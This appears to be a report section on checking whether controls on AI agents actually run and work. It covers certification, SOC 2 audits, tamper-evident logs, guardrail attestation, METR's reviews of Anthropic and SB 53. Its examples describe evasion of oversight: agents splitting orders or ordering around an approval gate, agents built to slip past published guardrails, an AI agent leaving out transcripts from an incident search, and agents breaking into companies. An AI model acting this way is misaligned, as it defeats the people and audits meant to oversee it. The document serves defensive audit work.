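| The control had the intended effect | Attempts to break the rule, and payment records from outside the control | No |

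A specification can describe software that nobody switched on, so an auditor checking the design should also look at the installed settings. To show that the gate ran, the auditor needs records the system made while it operated. Even perfect records would not show that the gate had the intended effect, because an agent could split a €12,000 purchase into three orders without triggering it.

A control can also stop running without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Readers of its earlier documents could not have detected the gap.

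Koch calls an assurance claim without evidence "merely a promise" and suggests judging evidence by whether a third party could later determine which policy applied, whether the guardrail ran, and who was responsible for the decision.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 have to meet the general rules for certifying management systems and also ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know. Firms without accreditation can sell certificates too, so a customer should check who accredited the certifier.

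Certification follows a three-year cycle:

1. **Stage 1:** The auditor reviews the main documents, such as the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready for a full audit.
2. **Stage 2:** The auditor interviews staff and examines records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe. It must resolve any major failure before it can receive a certificate.
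3. **Surveillance:** The auditor returns at least once a year to check part of the system.
4. **Recertification:** The auditor reviews the whole system again before the certificate expires.

Auditors check samples because they cannot read every record. If a gate failed to hold 5% of large orders and an auditor checked 25 of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If the gate failed 1% of the time, the chance would be about 78%. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones, which may be more expensive.

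An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the management system, within the scope the organisation chose. It does not mean that anyone tested the procurement agent or found it safe. The general certification rules forbid certified companies to use the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or in any way that suggests the product conforms. A supplier that advertises a "certified AI agent" on the basis of this certificate is misusing it.

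### Audits of operating effectiveness

Accountants have long distinguished between whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout a period, which they call operating effectiveness. SOC 2 reports, which many cloud and software companies give their customers, come in two versions based on this distinction. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

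| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the auditor examines** | Whether the management system meets the standard | Whether controls are suitably designed | Whether controls are suitably designed and operated effectively |
| **Time covered** | Three years, with yearly visits | One date | A period, usually three to twelve months |
| **What the customer gets** | A certificate stating the scope | A description of the controls and the auditor's opinion | The same, plus each test and its result |

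If a Type II audit of the approval gate found that one of 25 sampled orders had no earlier approval, the report would list the exception, and the customer could ask what happened. A customer of a company with only an ISO certificate would probably never learn of such a lapse.

The auditor can still miss the split order if the sample comes from a list of orders above €5,000. The three orders of €4,000 are not on that list, and every order that is may have been properly approved. To find the split, the auditor would have to start with all orders and group them by request. A Type II report is therefore good evidence that a control ran as described, but how well it shows the control's effect depends on the description and the choice of tests. SOC 2 also has no standard set of controls for AI agents, so the company could leave its agent's spending limit out of the audit.

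### Records that expose later changes

An auditor who arrives months after an order has to trust that nobody edited the log in the meantime. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format for records that makes such changes detectable. It separates four events that an ordinary log might combine in one line such as "order approved". For a €6,000 order of laptops that a manager has approved, the records would be:

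1. **Decision:** The policy component releases the order and records the basis for doing so.
2. **Control:** The sender reports dispatching the instruction to the ordering system. A separate record from the receiving side can confirm its arrival.
3. **Execution:** The ordering system reports that it carried out the action, failed to, or suppressed it.
4. **Effect:** An observer reports what happened afterwards, for example that the vendor confirmed the order.

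Each of these events can happen without the next. The Control and Execution records also contain fingerprints of the action authorised and the action carried out. If the agent changed the vendor after the manager's approval, the two fingerprints would differ.

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, which change completely if the data changes at all. Each record also has a hash of its own:

hₙ = SHA-256(tag, recordₙ)

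SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the tag identifies the format version and the type of record. Recordₙ includes hₙ₋₁, the hash of the record before it, so the records form a chain. If someone changes the €6,000 order to €4,600 in the log, the hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

A hash chain alone will not stop a forger, who could change a record and then recompute every later hash. AIREP therefore adds digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. These expose changes by an outsider, but the company holds its own key and could sign an altered chain. It could also delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

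The remedy is for an independent witness to periodically sign a statement of the chain's length and latest hash. An auditor can then compare the company's log with that statement and detect whether any entries it covers were deleted or rewritten. This depends on the witness being honest, since a dishonest one could sign two conflicting versions of the chain.

Checking software then compares the records and reports any that are missing or contradictory. Missing evidence never counts as a pass, which is an improvement on logs where the absence of an error message looks like success. But a valid record can still be false, because a signature only proves that the company made the statement. A company can sign a statement that a manager approved an order when no manager did. The current version also does not require a copy of the exact policy in force at the time, so an auditor may be unable to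 repeat the original decision.

AIREP is still experimental. An independently written verifier agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 test cases, and in the other case the expected result was wrong. No outside developer has yet produced records in the current version for another outsider to verify, and Abak has not measured the system's performance under heavy use.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

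A developer could advertise a guardrail for an agent it offers over the internet, then skip running it to save money, and nobody outside would see the difference. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose hardware can certify which program is running in it. Issuing such a certificate is called attestation.

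The method works as follows:

1. The developer publishes the guardrail's code, together with a wrapper program that passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it, and loads both into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash, m, of the loaded program.
3. The developer adds the agent itself, which can stay secret.
4. When a user sends a message x and the agent produces a response r, the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the hardware signs a document containing m and d.
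5. The user computes the expected m from the published code and d from the conversation, and checks both values and the signature.

The researchers attacked their own system by altering the guardrail's code (10 trials), the signed document (100 trials) or the response (100 trials), and verification caught every attempt. Running in the protected area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The computer they rented cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent, though the difference would hardly matter to a bank.

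A valid proof shows that a particular guardrail ran before a particular response, but not that the response was safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a harmful reply could get past it and still have a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the published code and design an agent that gets around it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a genuine proof along with misleading advice. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the wider research community has tested. This would help, but somebody would have to maintain a list of those guardrails.

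The user must also trust the cloud provider that runs the hardware and any outside service the guardrail calls. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on such a service. If the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail.

### Actions that never reach the log

Both methods protect evidence only about actions that pass through the control. If the procurement agent orders directly on a supplier's website, the approval gate creates no record. The chain stays intact, every signature is valid, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. Abak states that the absence of an Execution record does not prove that nothing happened.

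An auditor can look for actions that bypassed the approval gate by checking records the agent does not control. Every payment on the company's bank statement should match an approved order, and a payment without a match suggests that the gate can be bypassed. This works well for money because banks keep their own records, but less well for data because copying a customer list leaves the original in place. Network logs kept by a separate gateway can help if all traffic has to pass through it.

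Complete logs help only if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company's first search of test transcripts missed one of the four break-ins by Claude models. An AI agent had helped select the transcripts and had left out a set with internet access. Staff discovered the omission while gathering material to share with METR, an outside reviewer, before METR had examined anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

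### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is an example of outside assurance of a leading developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The section also described how the company monitored its staff's use of AI, including with automated checks after the event and measures that block actions.

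Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, but relied on no other evidence. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

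Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples withheld from the public, that Anthropic's monitoring system was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

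The public therefore learned that the confidential examples made the monitoring look weaker than the public report did, but not what the examples were. Knowing this is useful because it helps readers of the public report avoid overrating the monitoring. But METR had read a description of the controls and had not tested them, so its review is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about whether the monitors ran or caught what they should.

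Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. But *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions.

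In November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

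| | October review | November documents |
|---|---|---|
| **What METR saw** | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other data |
| **What Anthropic could do** | Veto or redact | Redact non-public information |
| **What it withheld** | Nothing from the review itself | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment of research acceleration |

Greater access left the assessor better informed but made its publication harder to check. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

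### Auditors paid by the audited

Companies usually choose and pay their own certification bodies and SOC 2 auditors, and an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Accreditation rules reduce this conflict of interest by forbidding certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems.

Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose some factories in Gujarat, India, for a new system of pollution audits. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those under the old system, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The factories audited under the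 new system also cut their pollution. A regulator could organise AI audits in the same way, although few organisations can currently assess the most advanced models.

An evaluator can lack independence for reasons other than money. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls short of the independence expected of an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

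METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. Besides the criticisms of October and November, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in an updated review.

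The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can end their access when their findings become inconvenient. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Access is more secure under the EU code of practice. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories must give several independent external evaluators free access to their models, including the models' recorded reasoning.

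### Secrecy

Some evidence would help attackers if published, and some would help competitors. Anthropic said its November redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. Such secrecy is often justified, but a company can also cite the same reasons to hide an embarrassing failure.

The usual answer is to let a trusted outsider see the evidence and publish a conclusion. Readers of the published version can lose little that matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator can also see the evidence. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office their safety frameworks unredacted.

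Hashes are a partial technical solution, since a company can publish a record's hash now and show the record to an auditor later. But Abak warns that a hash does not hide content that is easy to guess. If a record contained only an order's value in whole euros, a competitor could hash every amount up to €100,000 and see which one matched.

### Immature tests

Auditors of AI agents often have no agreed test or pass mark, whereas auditors of fire doors know how long a door should resist a fire and how to test it. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic became less sure of its rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Commenting on METR's new access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

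NIST is trying to make AI evaluation more systematic. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft of NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The resulting assessment is called a "TEVV-Athlon", after test, evaluation, verification and validation. It puts the AI system through a set of events that produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the method for many kinds of AI, including agents, and took comments on the draft until 6 October.

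A company could use this approach to check whether its approval gate has the intended effect. In one event, it might ask the procurement agent to buy €12,000 of laptops urgently, and record whether the agent splits the order and whether anything stops it. A general test of language models would probably not include that case. However, two suppliers may use different tailored tests, which leaves a customer unable to compare their results. A supplier that designs its own events can also choose easy ones, so an outsider needs to see the test as well as the score.

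### Verification under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify that they do. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and says it may reach only egregious cases. It quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which concluded that independent verification is necessary to validate industry claims.

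The criticism is largely right. The act protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but none of these provisions requires a developer to give an auditor access. If a developer's monitoring stopped working, and there was no incident and no employee willing to report the failure, the developer could remain in breach for months without the state knowing.

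Legislators in Illinois and Michigan have introduced bills that would require third-party audits. The White House accord's pledge on outside auditors has no legal force. An audit requirement would need to give auditors access to system records and let them run their own tests, because an auditor limited to the published framework could confirm only that a policy exists.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that a legal power to demand evidence can reveal much more than voluntary disclosure. According to the complaint, the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents far more often than it had disclosed publicly. But the state started asking only after the agents had broken into another company.
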